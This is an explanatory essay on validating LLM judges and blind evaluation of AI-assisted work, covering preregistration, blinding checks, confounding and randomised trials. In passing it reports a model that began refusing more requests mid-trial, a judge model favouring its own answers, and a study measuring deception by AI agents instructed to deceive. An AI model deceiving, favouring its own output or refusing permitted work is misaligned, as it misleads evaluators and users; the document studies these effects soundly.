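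Passing a test also means less if the company tried several judges and reported only the one that passed. A judge with a shift of 0.2 has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing the swapped-ending test once. If the company tries five such judges on separate sets of logs, the chance that at least one passes is about 12 per cent. After a failure, the company can revise the prompt, but it should report the failure and test the new version on fresh material.

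Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the method and the analysis before collecting the results. For an LLM judge, the method includes the exact model and prompt. Baumann and colleagues could produce a false effect for almost every hypothesis by choosing among models and prompts. They could also make 98.1 per cent of the true effects disappear and reverse the direction of 68.3 per cent. They recommend registering the configuration in advance and reporting every combination tried.

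Preregistration prevents a researcher from choosing a judge for the results it gives, but the registered judge may still be wrong. Baumann and colleagues could explain some of the variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion, and differences between prompts accounted for less than 1 per cent of that explained variation. The risk was highest, near 70 per cent, when a result was close to the threshold for significance. The company therefore probably can't protect itself by writing an especially careful prompt, and it should be cautious about a barely significant gap.

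A small change to a rubric can alter a ranking. Chang and colleagues rewrote the criterion their judges had disagreed on so that the top mark required explicit arithmetic with cash and borrowing limits. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 explanations, the average fell by 0.42 points and Claude lost first place on that criterion to Qwen3. The new wording may well be better, but a researcher who knew both rankings could justify either version. In Zhou's programming test, Llama and Mistral judges rejected too many programs when given a strict prompt and accepted far too many of the same programs when given a lenient one.

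Some conclusions hold even when the judge changes. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers had several other models rescore stored records of AI agents' behaviour. The measured rates changed, sometimes substantially, but every judge found more deception among agents instructed to deceive. The company could register a main judge and a second judge to check whether its conclusion depends on the choice of judge.

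As well as the model and the prompt, the record should cover the settings, the software that reads the verdicts and the system that runs the model. Usami and colleagues treat these additions as parts of the judge and count a change in any of them as a new judge. They set a limit of 1 per cent for unusable verdicts. One model exceeded it by wrapping 211 of its 612 verdicts in formatting that the rules didn't allow, so they reported no test results for that model. If the company's judge returned unusable scores mainly for long logs from troubled projects, dropping those logs would remove mostly failed projects.

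The company's record might include these tests:

| Test | The judge fails if | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped endings in 200 logs | The 95% interval for the shift extends beyond ±0.2 | Withdraws any claim based on complete logs |
| Reworded copies of 200 plans | The 95% interval for the change extends beyond ±0.2 | Withdraws comparisons between plans in different styles |
| Planted defects in 40 plans | Fewer than 32 damaged plans score below their originals | Stops calling the scores a measure of planning |
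| Standard instructions in every log | The 95% interval for the gap between released and unreleased projects extends beyond ±0.2 | Withdraws the planning claim until it finds the leak |
| Hidden count of checks | Plans scored 5 have checks for no more of their steps than plans scored 3 | Stops calling the scores a measure of planning |
| Valid output | More than 1% of calls return no usable score | Reports no result from that run |

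These marks are choices, and another company might reasonably set stricter ones. What matters is that it sets them before it knows the scores.

Outsiders also need to know when the company wrote the record. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) saved its plan in a private repository before running the main study, and acknowledges that this gives less assurance than a public record with an independent time stamp. A private file can remind a team what it predicted, but it won't convince someone who suspects that the team changed the file later. The company could deposit its plan in a public registry.

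### If the judge passes everything

A judge could pass all these tests and still not measure planning. A judge that only counted the words in each plan would ignore the endings and give the standard instructions the same score in every log. It would also detect a deleted check, because the plan would be shorter, and plans with more checks might well be longer. Rewording a plan while keeping its length roughly the same wouldn't expose the judge. The company would catch it by moving a step to the wrong place, which leaves the word count unchanged, but some other false measure might pass that test too.

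The objection is correct, and no finite list of tests can remove it. But a test can rule out a particular alternative explanation. If the judge passes the swapped-ending test and the released projects still score half a point higher, the final pages of the logs are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The company would still need other evidence, usually including human reference labels, that the scores reflect what experienced engineers mean by a good plan.

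Passing a test is good evidence of a judge's quality only if a poor judge would have failed. Chen and colleagues found that a program using only surface features, such as length and punctuation, could match 62 per cent of the preferences in RewardBench 2. Reaching a pass mark of 60 per cent on that benchmark would therefore be almost no evidence that a judge is good. Usami and colleagues' pass mark of 75 per cent is more demanding, especially since they matched their pairs for length.

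*SANE* (2026) compares two sets of tests by how well they separate good judges from bad ones. SANE's own tests use edits that have a known effect on the correct score and are tailored to what the judge is supposed to measure. Across 11 judge models, the results had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human labels. The correlation was 0.10 for pass rates on the other set, the Judge Reliability Harness, because judges of very different quality all passed most of its tests. The comparison covers only one criterion, whether a text is faithful to its source, but it shows that a high pass rate can be very weak evidence that a judge is good.

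A judge that passes on one set of material may also fail on another. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth among the judges on one benchmark and nineteenth on another. In a larger test of 485 questions by Usami and colleagues, a Qwen model passed both marks overall with the strict prompt, but it chose the better answer only 38 per cent of the time on questions that required following precise instructions. The company should therefore test the judge on its own logs and check the results separately for each kind of project that matters to its claim.

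It should also repeat the tests when the logs change. Many teams monitor a judge by periodically having it rescore a fixed set of labelled examples. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* points out that this can show only whether the judge has changed, since the examples stay the same. If the company's staff switch to a new AI assistant that writes longer and more polished plans, the judge could still score every old example correctly while overrating every new plan.

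## Does blinding hold for AI-assisted work, and what have blind studies found?

A market report written with AI help may still show signs of it after researchers remove the labels, whereas a placebo can be made to look exactly like the drug. Researchers therefore need to check whether the blinding worked and estimate how much a partial failure could have changed the result.

### How well judges recognise AI writing

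Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether their blinding held in *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, though they compared an AI system with clinicians rather than AI-assisted with unassisted work. Six senior British diabetes specialists and a system built on GPT-5.1 answered the same patients' questions about glucose readings. Three specialists rated each of the 288 anonymous answers, never their own, and guessed whether a clinician or a language model had written it.

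The six specialists guessed the source correctly in 697 of 864 ratings and wrongly in 100, and chose "not sure" in 67. Five of them were right in at least 82 per cent of their definite guesses, and the sixth in exactly half. Each question had one answer from the AI and one from a clinician, so a specialist who recognised either one knew the source of both. Length probably made many answers easy to identify, because the AI's averaged 211 words and the clinicians' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians.

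The specialists were much better at recognising the source of an answer than at agreeing on its quality. The reliability of a single specialist's overall score was 0.27, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was 0.15 among the AI's answers alone and 0.05 among the clinicians' answers alone. Much of the specialists' agreement was that the AI's answers were better.

The editors would probably find the market reports harder to sort, because analysts who work with an assistant usually edit what it writes, and those who only ask it to check figures or criticise a draft may hand in no machine-written prose.

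Code can also contain clues to who wrote it. Before METR asked software maintainers to review changes written by AI agents, it deleted debugging files the agents had left behind. METR did this so the agents wouldn't lose marks for files nobody had told them to remove, but deleting them also removed a clue that the code came from an AI.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), models and physicians compared the same unlabelled answers from four AI tools. GPT-5.5 markedly favoured its own answers, which the physicians ranked last. This preference doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 recognised the answers as its own.

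### Asking the judges to guess

Researchers can check a blind by asking the judges which condition they think each piece of work belongs to, with "don't know" as a permitted answer. Bang's index, named after the statistician Heejung Bang, summarises the guesses separately for each condition:

index = (correct − wrong) / all judged

Suppose editors judge 100 assisted reports and guess correctly for 60, wrongly for 20, and say "don't know" for 20. The index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40. It would be 1 if they guessed all 100 correctly, 0 if correct and wrong guesses were equally common, and −1 if they guessed all 100 wrongly. If the editors recognise some reports and guess right as often as wrong on the rest, those guesses cancel out and the index equals the share they recognised.

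An index for one condition means little without the index for the other, because editors who suspect AI everywhere will be right about most assisted reports:

| What the editors do | Index for assisted reports | Index for unassisted reports |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 60 right and 20 wrong out of 100 in each group | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Call 70 per cent of the reports in each group assisted | 0.40 | −0.40 |
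| Call every report assisted | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Only the editors in the top row can tell the two groups apart. When the groups differ in size, overall accuracy can be high even if reviewers can't tell them apart. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by AI and 47 written by people, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have been right 86 per cent of the time.

Guo and colleagues report the specialists' guesses only for the two sources combined, but the totals still limit how low each source's index can be. Each source received 432 ratings, so the two indices must average 597/864, or 0.69. Since neither can exceed 1, neither can be below 0.38. The specialists therefore recognised a good deal of both the AI's and the clinicians' writing.

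Small studies can't measure the index precisely. With 100 assisted reports and one guess each, an index of 0.40 has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.24 to 0.56. With the 20 assisted reports in the market-report trial, the interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.75. Having several editors guess on each report would narrow the interval, but less than the same number of guesses on separate reports would, because one revealing line could give all the editors the answer.

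The timing of the question also matters. Guo and colleagues collected the guess along with the quality scores, so the specialists knew from their first answer to look out for a machine. The editors should score all forty reports first, then guess on a second pass once the scores are locked.

An LLM judge can make its guesses in a separate call. A high index would then show that the text contains usable clues, but the judge may not have used them while scoring. An index near zero wouldn't rule out bias, because the judge could still favour a familiar style that it can't attribute to anyone.

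### What a correct guess means

Judges can also guess correctly because the work is better. Suppose the AI assistant improves the market reports by 0.4 standard deviations, and the editors can't recognise machine-written prose but expect AI to help. If they call the better half of the reports "assisted", they will be right about 58 per cent of the time, which gives an index of about 0.16 for each group. The editors scored the reports on their merits and then inferred the condition from the scores, so the blind has not failed.

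Editors who expect AI to make the work worse would make the opposite mistake and call the worse half "assisted". Their index would be about −0.16, which could partly hide a real ability to recognise the style.

The specialists in the diabetes study may also have used quality to guess which answers came from the AI. The published rank test implies that the AI's answer had the lower average score on at most 30 of the 144 questions, so picking the better answer in each pair as the AI's would often have been right. It's unclear from the guesses alone whether the specialists recognised the AI and scored it generously, or liked an answer and concluded that it came from the AI.

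Asking judges for their reasons helps a little. "It offered to expand on any point" refers to a giveaway, whereas "it covered every competitor" refers to quality. But many reasons refer to both. In METR's review, maintainers could reject a change for poor code quality, which included verbosity and not following the project's conventions. Verbosity might make a maintainer suspect an AI, but it is also a legitimate reason to reject the change.

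Researchers can also measure how far editors' scores shift when the editors believe a report had AI help. They could give a second panel only unassisted reports and label half of them, chosen at random, as "written with AI". Any difference in average scores beyond chance would come from the label. Because this deceives the editors, the researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and couldn't use the same editors in the main trial.

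### How much bias gets past a partly failed blind

If editors suspect AI in a share p of the assisted reports and a share q of the unassisted ones, and a suspicion shifts their scores by s, then

false effect = s × (p − q)

The whole shift enters the result with full labels, when p is 1 and q is 0, and none of it does with a perfect blind, when p and q are equal. In the top row of the table, the editors suspect AI in 60 per cent of the assisted reports and 20 per cent of the unassisted ones, so 40 per cent of the shift remains in the result. In the earlier example, where the true benefit and the shift were both 0.4 standard deviations, this imperfect blind would reduce the measured effect from 0.80 to 0.56. The formula assumes that a suspicion moves scores as much as a label does, though an uncertain suspicion probably moves them less. It also assumes that "don't know" means no shift.

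In the diabetes study, the AI's answers scored 0.78 points higher than the clinicians' on a five-point scale. If the specialists were equally often unsure about both kinds of answer, the formula gives roughly 69 per cent as the share of any bias that remained despite blinding. Knowing that an answer came from an AI would then have to raise its score by about 1.1 points to explain the entire lead. Unblinded assessors in medical trials shifted scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations, which would be under 0.2 points here. Favouritism towards AI therefore probably doesn't explain most of the lead, and if the specialists distrusted AI, the true lead is larger.

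The specialists raised safety concerns about the two sources equally often, but 20 of their 23 optional written explanations were about the AI's answers. Most of these concerned the rules for prescribing one class of drug, so the AI may simply have made a recognisable mistake. Some distrust of AI may also have made the specialists readier to explain a problem when they thought a machine had caused it.

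### Rewriting everything in one style

A person or a language model could rewrite every report in one style. This would remove stock phrases and differences in length or layout, but also part of the quality the editors are supposed to judge.

In the diabetes study, the AI's lead was largest for empathy (1.06 points), almost as large for actionability (how clear and feasible the suggested next steps were), and 0.56 points for clinical accuracy. Rewriting all the answers in a neutral clinical tone would probably have removed much of the lead in empathy but kept most of the lead in accuracy. The study would then have tested the narrower question of who gave the better information.

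Rewriting can also shrink differences in substance. La Gaceta's *La IA puede acelerar el trabajo jurídico* describes an experiment by Nicholas Bednar and colleagues with 91 law students. When the students used AI to revise their own texts, the weaker ones improved and the stronger ones got worse. A model that rewrote the market reports might have the same effect. If it halved the true difference between the two groups and the scores varied as much as before, the researchers would need four times as many reports to detect the difference.

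The choice of rewriter can introduce its own bias. A model related to the analysts' assistant would leave the assisted reports almost untouched and change the others heavily, so any mistakes would mostly affect the unassisted group. It is safer to have one panel score the original reports and another score the rewritten ones, and ask both to guess which reports were AI-assisted. If the benefit remains after rewriting and the second panel can't tell the groups apart, recognition of AI style is unlikely to explain it. If the benefit disappears, the researchers still won't know whether they removed a bias or a real improvement in the writing.

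### Legal work with and without AI

Researchers have run randomised trials with blind grading since the early days of these tools. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had 60 law students each complete four tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4, and then graded the results blind, according to the abstract that beSpacific published in 2023. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) report that GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently, and that the weakest students gained most.

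*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with professionals and newer models. Park's Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), describes the design in detail. The researchers randomly gave 90 of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms InFlow, an AI writing tool that Google was developing. The other 43 used their usual legal software. All the lawyers drafted parts of patents for invented products from an inventor's notes and drawings. About three months into the trial, they also corrected a patent draft full of errors, with no AI allowed.

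Six attorneys from a separate law firm scored the work. Each piece went to two of them, chosen at random, who didn't know which group its author belonged to. They rated five qualities from 1 to 5, including technical accuracy and whether the patent would stand up in court.

| Task | Completed with AI tool / without | Lead of the group with the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting after about 10 days | 70 / 35 | 0.34 standard deviations |
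| Harder drafting task after about 90 days | 67 / 31 | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Correcting a draft after about 90 days, no AI for anyone | 62 / 29 | 0.45 among senior lawyers, no average lead among junior ones |

Neither Park's description of the scoring nor the plan registered before the trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), mentions asking the attorneys to guess who had used AI. Readers can still estimate how recognition might have affected the scores. If the attorneys recognised the assisted drafts as well as the diabetes specialists recognised AI answers, and shifted their scores by 0.23 standard deviations in favour of AI, bias would account for 0.16 of the measured gain of 0.34, leaving a true gain of 0.18. If they shifted their scores against AI by the same amount, the true gain would be 0.50.

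Recognition was probably weaker than that. InFlow could rewrite a sentence or insert new text, but it could also give feedback or search a document for inconsistencies, and those functions leave the lawyer's wording in place. Patent claims also follow strict conventions, which may make AI-written text harder to recognize.

Chance is a bigger worry than the blinding. In a simple comparison of 70 drafts with 35, the standard error would be about 0.21, so a gain of 0.34 is only about 1.6 standard errors. The actual analysis accounts for the different firms and may be more precise. The two drafting tasks gave similar results, which is reassuring, although mostly the same lawyers did both. The two attorneys' scores for the same work correlated moderately (0.47 to 0.59). This disagreement makes a real gain harder to detect but doesn't favour either group.

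The blind is harder to break in the correction task, because nobody had AI help and the submitted edits should contain no machine-written text. Lawyers might have picked up phrases from three months with the tool, but those would be a much weaker clue. As far as blinding is concerned, the senior lawyers' lead of 0.45 is therefore more convincing.

The result for junior lawyers, those with less than seven years' experience, is much weaker evidence. Only 24 of them completed the task, 17 with the tool and 7 without it. A simple comparison of groups this small is uncertain by almost 0.9 standard deviations either way, so it can't rule out a large benefit or a large loss. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that the juniors who had used AI received more high scores and more low ones, but a handful of people could produce that pattern.

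The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash score everything, but sensibly treated its scores as supplementary, since InFlow also used Google's models and the judge might have preferred familiar text. Market Business News adds that Google paid for the trial and that the participating firms draft patents for Google. Blind scoring by outsiders protects against some of a sponsor's possible influence, but not its influence on the choice of tasks or tool.

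People in the industry make stronger claims. Davis (2026), in *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told a conference that, in blind tests, experienced attorneys often judge AI-drafted patents superior to human ones. Those tests would compare AI with people, and no one can check how they worked from a conference remark.

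### When the judge may have seen the work before

METR's review, published in March 2026, shows a case where editing cannot guarantee blinding. METR asked four maintainers whether they would accept pull requests, which are proposed code changes, to their projects. Five AI models had written the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The models worked alone, so this is also not a study of AI-assisted work.

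The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written for the same problems. METR used these as a baseline because the projects had accepted them all. It uploaded every change to a private copy of the relevant project and didn't tell the maintainers where any of them came from. But the human changes had been part of the public projects for years, and a maintainer might even have approved one personally. METR acknowledges that maintainers might remember them.

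The maintainers accepted 32 of the 47 human changes, or 68 per cent. METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent received an adjusted rate of 50 per cent. The models' adjusted acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points lower than their pass rates on the automatic tests, and METR concluded that maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

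If some maintainers remembered a human change and approved it for that reason, the baseline is too high and the AI models look worse than they should. For example, if maintainers would have accepted only 60 per cent of the human changes without such memories, the model with a raw rate of 34 per cent would score 57. Maintainers who recognised AI-written code and disliked it would also lower the models' scores. METR asked maintainers for their decision, reasons and confidence, but not to guess the source, so the size of these effects is unknown.

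Any bias from maintainers remembering the human changes can't be extreme, because a maintainer who remembered and automatically approved every one would have accepted all 47, and the panel turned down 15. The small number of human changes is a more definite problem. Their 68 per cent acceptance rate has an interval from about 55 to 81, which METR left out of its margins of error. Within that range, the same model's score could be from 42 to 62. The newest AI model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and METR notes that later models may do better.

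The plan for the patent trial had a similar problem. In addition to the invented tasks, Autor proposed that Google's own patent lawyers score real drafts, to compare the two groups' work with each other and with patents the firms had written before they had the tool. The lawyers would score each new draft when it arrived, without knowing which group it came from, so the comparison between groups could be blind. But they would know that a draft for an invention Google was about to patent wasn't one of the older patents, so they couldn't be blind when comparing new work with earlier work.

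### Citations that identify the tool

Feng and colleagues faced the problem that evidence a judge needs can also reveal which tool wrote an answer. They compared OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for doctors, with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In each comparison, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers with identical layouts and the tools' names hidden.

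Citations matter in medicine because a doctor may want to check a claim before acting on it. But citations might also reveal which tool wrote an answer, since a regular user could recognise the kind of sources it tends to cite. The researchers randomly assigned about two-thirds of the 149 physicians to see only the text of the answers, and the rest to see the citations as well. They used the group without citations for their main result.

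OpenEvidence came first. On accuracy, it won 24.7 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost 21.1 points more than it won. OpenEvidence also led when the physicians saw citations, so its lead doesn't depend on citations revealing its name.

A larger lead with citations shown would have been hard to interpret, because it could have come either from physicians recognizing which answer was which or from better sources. But hiding citations makes ratings of source quality hard to interpret too. The largest lead, 38.8 points, was for source quality, which physicians in the main group rated without seeing the citations. They may have relied on studies mentioned in the text, or the ratings may reflect a halo effect.

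Someone who uses a tool every day might also recognise its answers from the text alone. About half of the physicians had an OpenEvidence account, so the researchers analysed users and non-users separately. OpenEvidence led in both groups, but by less among non-users. This could be because users recognised its style or had grown used to it, although people who like such answers are also more likely to open an account. The lead among non-users is the safer estimate, but it still comes from questions that OpenEvidence's own customers had asked, and the company sent out the surveys.

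### Reviews of scholarly articles

Times Higher Education reports that Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard took 134 human reviews of 124 scholarly papers and had Claude Opus write a review to match each one. The human reviews came from a service that pays reviewers and keeps reviewers and authors anonymous to each other. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI's review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI's review 87 per cent of the time.

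If each editor judged all ten pairs, 87 per cent is 26 of 30 verdicts, which is unlikely to be luck. Even if the three verdicts on each pair count as one, coin tosses would favour the AI's review in at least nine of ten pairs only about 1 per cent of the time.

The news report explains how the original reviews were blinded, but it doesn't mention any blinding for the editors' comparison. Former editors have read many human reviews and could probably recognise at least some of the AI reviews even without labels. That might have biased them for or against the AI. King said that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing. If the editors shared that expectation, their bias would have worked against the result. The sample was also small, with ten pairs from fields ranging from statistics to purely qualitative research.

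### When LLM judges and experts disagree

A blind judge can still value the wrong things. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, while the other led the model through steps such as looking for unstated assumptions, counterarguments and things the documents left out. The documents covered machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

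LLM judges preferred the step-by-step analyses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored them between 15.6 and 32.0 per cent higher, depending on the field, and judges from two other model families also scored them higher. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and asked only which analysis was better, judges from two families chose the step-by-step version in 96.2 per cent of comparisons.

Four human experts compared the analyses without knowing which method had produced each one. Two preferred the single prompt for its more concrete results and greater care with facts, one preferred the step-by-step version for its deeper inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference. The LLM judges had praised the step-by-step version most for bringing unstated assumptions to light, but the experts who preferred the single prompt said everybody in their field already knew these things.

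Four people are too few to establish which method experts in general prefer. But if experts shared the models' near-unanimous preference, it would be very unlikely for only one of the four to choose the step-by-step version. Both versions came from a language model, so the judges weren't preferring a machine to a person. Better blinding wouldn't have reduced the disagreement between the models and the experts, because the models were responding to a real feature of the text that some of the experts didn't value.

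Feng and colleagues found a similar divide when they gave three LLM judges the same unlabelled pairs of answers that the physicians saw. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which tool was best but not about the order of the others. On a scale where 1 is an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one, average agreement with the physicians was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. A panel combining the three models scored −0.07, lower than Gemini or Claude alone.

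*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, now old, on the qualifying exam for the Polish tribunal that hears disputes over public contracts. None passed the written part, in which candidates draft a judgment, and LLM judges' marks often differed from those of the official examining committee.

For the market reports, a blind LLM judge might therefore reward assisted work for spelling out points that an experienced client would find obvious. The researchers could check this by having a few blind editors score a sample of the same reports. If the model's scores show a benefit and the editors' scores don't, the researchers should report both results rather than treat the model's scores as a substitute for the editors'.

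## What does a causal claim need besides a blind judge?

Suppose the software company shows its judge only the plans, the judge passes every test, and the released projects still have better plans. The difference can no longer be explained by the judge knowing how the projects ended. But the company can't conclude that planning causes success, because something else could cause both the good plans and the releases.

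### Able developers

Able developers may write better plans and also ship more often for reasons unrelated to their plans. Ability would then be a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the result. Suppose able developers run half of the 200 projects. They write a good plan 70 per cent of the time and ship 70 per cent of the time, while the other developers do each 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that a good plan doesn't change any developer's chance of shipping.

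| Developers | Good plans | Of these, released | Poor plans | Of these, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 70 | 49 | 30 | 21 |
| Others | 30 | 9 | 70 | 21 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 100 | 42 |

Projects with good plans ship 16 percentage points more often, with a t-statistic of about 2.3. Even a judge that scored every plan perfectly would produce this result, although planning has no effect.

Comparing developers of equal ability removes the 16-point gap, since able developers ship 70 per cent of their projects with either kind of plan. But the company has to measure ability first, and if its measure puts one developer in five in the wrong group, about 11 points of the gap remain.

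There may be other confounders. A simple project is easier to plan and to finish, and a manager who believes in a project may allow time for planning and protect its budget. The company can adjust only for the confounders it has thought of and measured.

### Randomising the planning step

Random assignment deals with all of these other explanations at once, including the ones nobody has thought of. The company could randomly select half of its new projects and require each to have a written plan, with a way to check each step, before the assistant changes any file. The other projects would start as usual. Able developers and easy projects would then be spread evenly across both groups, apart from chance, so a clear difference in release rates would be an effect of the planning step.

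This trial can measure success from the release records, without a judge. A blind judge is still useful for checking whether the required step produced better plans. If it didn't, equal release rates would show only that the requirement failed, not that planning is useless.

The trial also tests a slightly different question from the original one. Developers who have to write a plan may treat it as a formality, so the trial could miss a real benefit of voluntary plans. Requiring a plan could also help for another reason, such as delaying the start until someone notices that the product isn't needed.

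Randomised trials need many projects. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the release rate from 42 to 58 per cent, the company would need about 150 projects in each group. Detecting a rise from 45 to 55 per cent would take about 390 in each group. It may therefore make sense to use the old logs to choose which planning step to test, and then run a trial to find out whether it works.

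### What threatens a randomised trial

Trials of AI assistance have practical problems that randomisation can't prevent. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running studies of how AI affects human performance. All but one of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and the interviews show what can go wrong but not how often.

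One danger is that the control group uses AI anyway. An interviewee pointed out that patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug elsewhere, whereas anyone with internet access can find a chatbot. In METR's first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers used AI in 3 of 54 screen recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. They also didn't use it in about 16 per cent of the recordings where it was allowed.

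*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a higher rate, estimating that 13 per cent of the control group had probably used AI. It based this on fragments of chatbot conversations and other signs of AI in the work of people who had left the experiment's web page, and on sudden jumps in word count. On that estimate, the difference in AI use between the two groups was about 70 percentage points instead of 100.

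If using AI improves market reports by 0.4 standard deviations, and the share of people using it differs by 70 percentage points between the groups, their average scores would differ by only 0.28 standard deviations. Dividing 0.28 by 0.7 recovers the 0.4, provided that being given the assistant affects the reports only through its use and that everyone benefits equally.

Some of Paskov's interviewees recommended removing control participants who break the rules by using AI. That can undo the randomisation. If the weakest writers are the ones who use AI, removing them leaves a stronger control group and hides part of the assistant's benefit. Analysing everyone in their assigned group and making cheating harder is safer. The interviewees suggested restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules for the two groups. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, in which participants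 can admit to using AI without penalty. Paying for good work makes a trial more realistic but gives the control group a stronger reason to cheat.

The AI system can change during a trial. One interviewee's team found that a model had started refusing more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison remains fair but measures the effect of a changing system. If only some participants have the new version, people in the same group no longer get the same treatment. Researchers can ask the provider to guarantee a fixed version, though the provider may refuse. They should at least record the version and run both groups over the same weeks.

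A causal claim also depends on who drops out and when. People who refuse to take part before random assignment, as many developers did in METR's follow-up, limit whom the result applies to. People who leave after assignment can bias the comparison itself. For example, if the weakest fifth of the unassisted analysts never hand in a report, the average quality of the remaining unassisted reports rises by about 0.35 standard deviations, so a true benefit of 0.4 standard deviations would look like 0.05.

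METR's first trial had little of this problem. Developers left seven tasks unfinished when AI was forbidden and six when it was allowed, and they said the rule wasn't the reason. Those who finished everything took 21 per cent longer with AI, close to the 19 per cent for all developers. In the patent lawyers' trial, about a fifth of each group was missing from the first task. The similar numbers are reassuring, but different kinds of people could still have left each group. The company can avoid the problem by keeping every abandoned project in its assigned group and counting it as unreleased.

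Researchers can't blind the participants, so the participants' expectations can also affect the result. Paskov and colleagues treat whether to count that effect as depending on what the trial is for. An employer deciding whether to buy the assistant may want to include the staff's enthusiasm, though enthusiasm may fade. A researcher measuring what the model itself contributes would want to exclude it.

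### When a blind judge makes unequal mistakes

Even if nobody cheats or drops out, a blind judge can create a false effect, because reports written with and without AI help may contain different kinds of mistakes, and some kinds are harder to spot.

Suppose the judge passes or fails each report, and half of the reports in each group are good. It passes 96 per cent of the good reports (its sensitivity) and rejects 60 per cent of the bad ones (its specificity). Out of every 100 reports in each group, it therefore passes 48 good ones and 20 bad ones, a pass rate of 68 per cent.

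Now suppose that bad reports written with AI are more polished, so the judge rejects only 40 per cent of them. It passes 48 good reports and 30 bad ones in that group, or 78 per cent. The assistant appears to raise the share of good reports by 10 points, although it has made no difference.

High overall accuracy can hide unequal errors of this kind. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), Crayton asked six language models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. Some prompts asked a model to reconsider its answer, and others pressed it to answer confidently. An automatic scorer labeled whether each response made an unsupported claim, and Crayton compared the scorer's labels with those of another language model.

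The scorer had an F1, a common measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, of 0.916 on a balanced sample of 288 responses. But it wrongly flagged between 2.6 and 33.3 per cent of acceptable responses, depending on which of the six kinds of prompt they answered. Each kind had only 48 responses, so chance could explain those differences.

A comparison on 300 matched cases is stronger evidence. According to the scorer, a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge led to 9.3 points more unsupported claims than a neutral prompt. According to the reference model, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction according to both models. The experiment shows that the two models disagreed by different amounts in different conditions, but it can't establish which was right because no human labelled the responses.

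### Correcting the pass rate

If researchers know how often the judge errs, they can work backwards from its pass rate. The judge passes some good work and some bad work, so

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the reports written without AI, this is (0.68 + 0.60 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.28/0.56, which is 50 per cent. For those written with AI, it is (0.78 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.96 + 0.40 − 1), or 0.18/0.36, which is also 50 per cent, so the false gap disappears.

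Epidemiologists have used this formula since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for LLM judges, with the judge's error rates estimated from labelled examples.

A judge's errors need correcting even when its error rates are the same for both groups, because they shrink real differences, as in the example of the two AI tutors. Suppose 60 per cent of the assisted reports and 40 per cent of the unassisted ones are good. If the judge has a sensitivity of 96 per cent and a specificity of 60 per cent for both groups, it passes 73.6 per cent of the assisted reports and 62.4 per cent of the others, so the true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11.2. The observed gap equals the true gap times (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.56, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*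 (2026) sets out.

The correction can make the error worse if researchers measure the error rates in one group and use them for both. In the example with no true difference, applying the unassisted group's specificity of 60 per cent to the assisted reports gives an estimated true share of 68 per cent and widens the false gap from 10 percentage points to 18.

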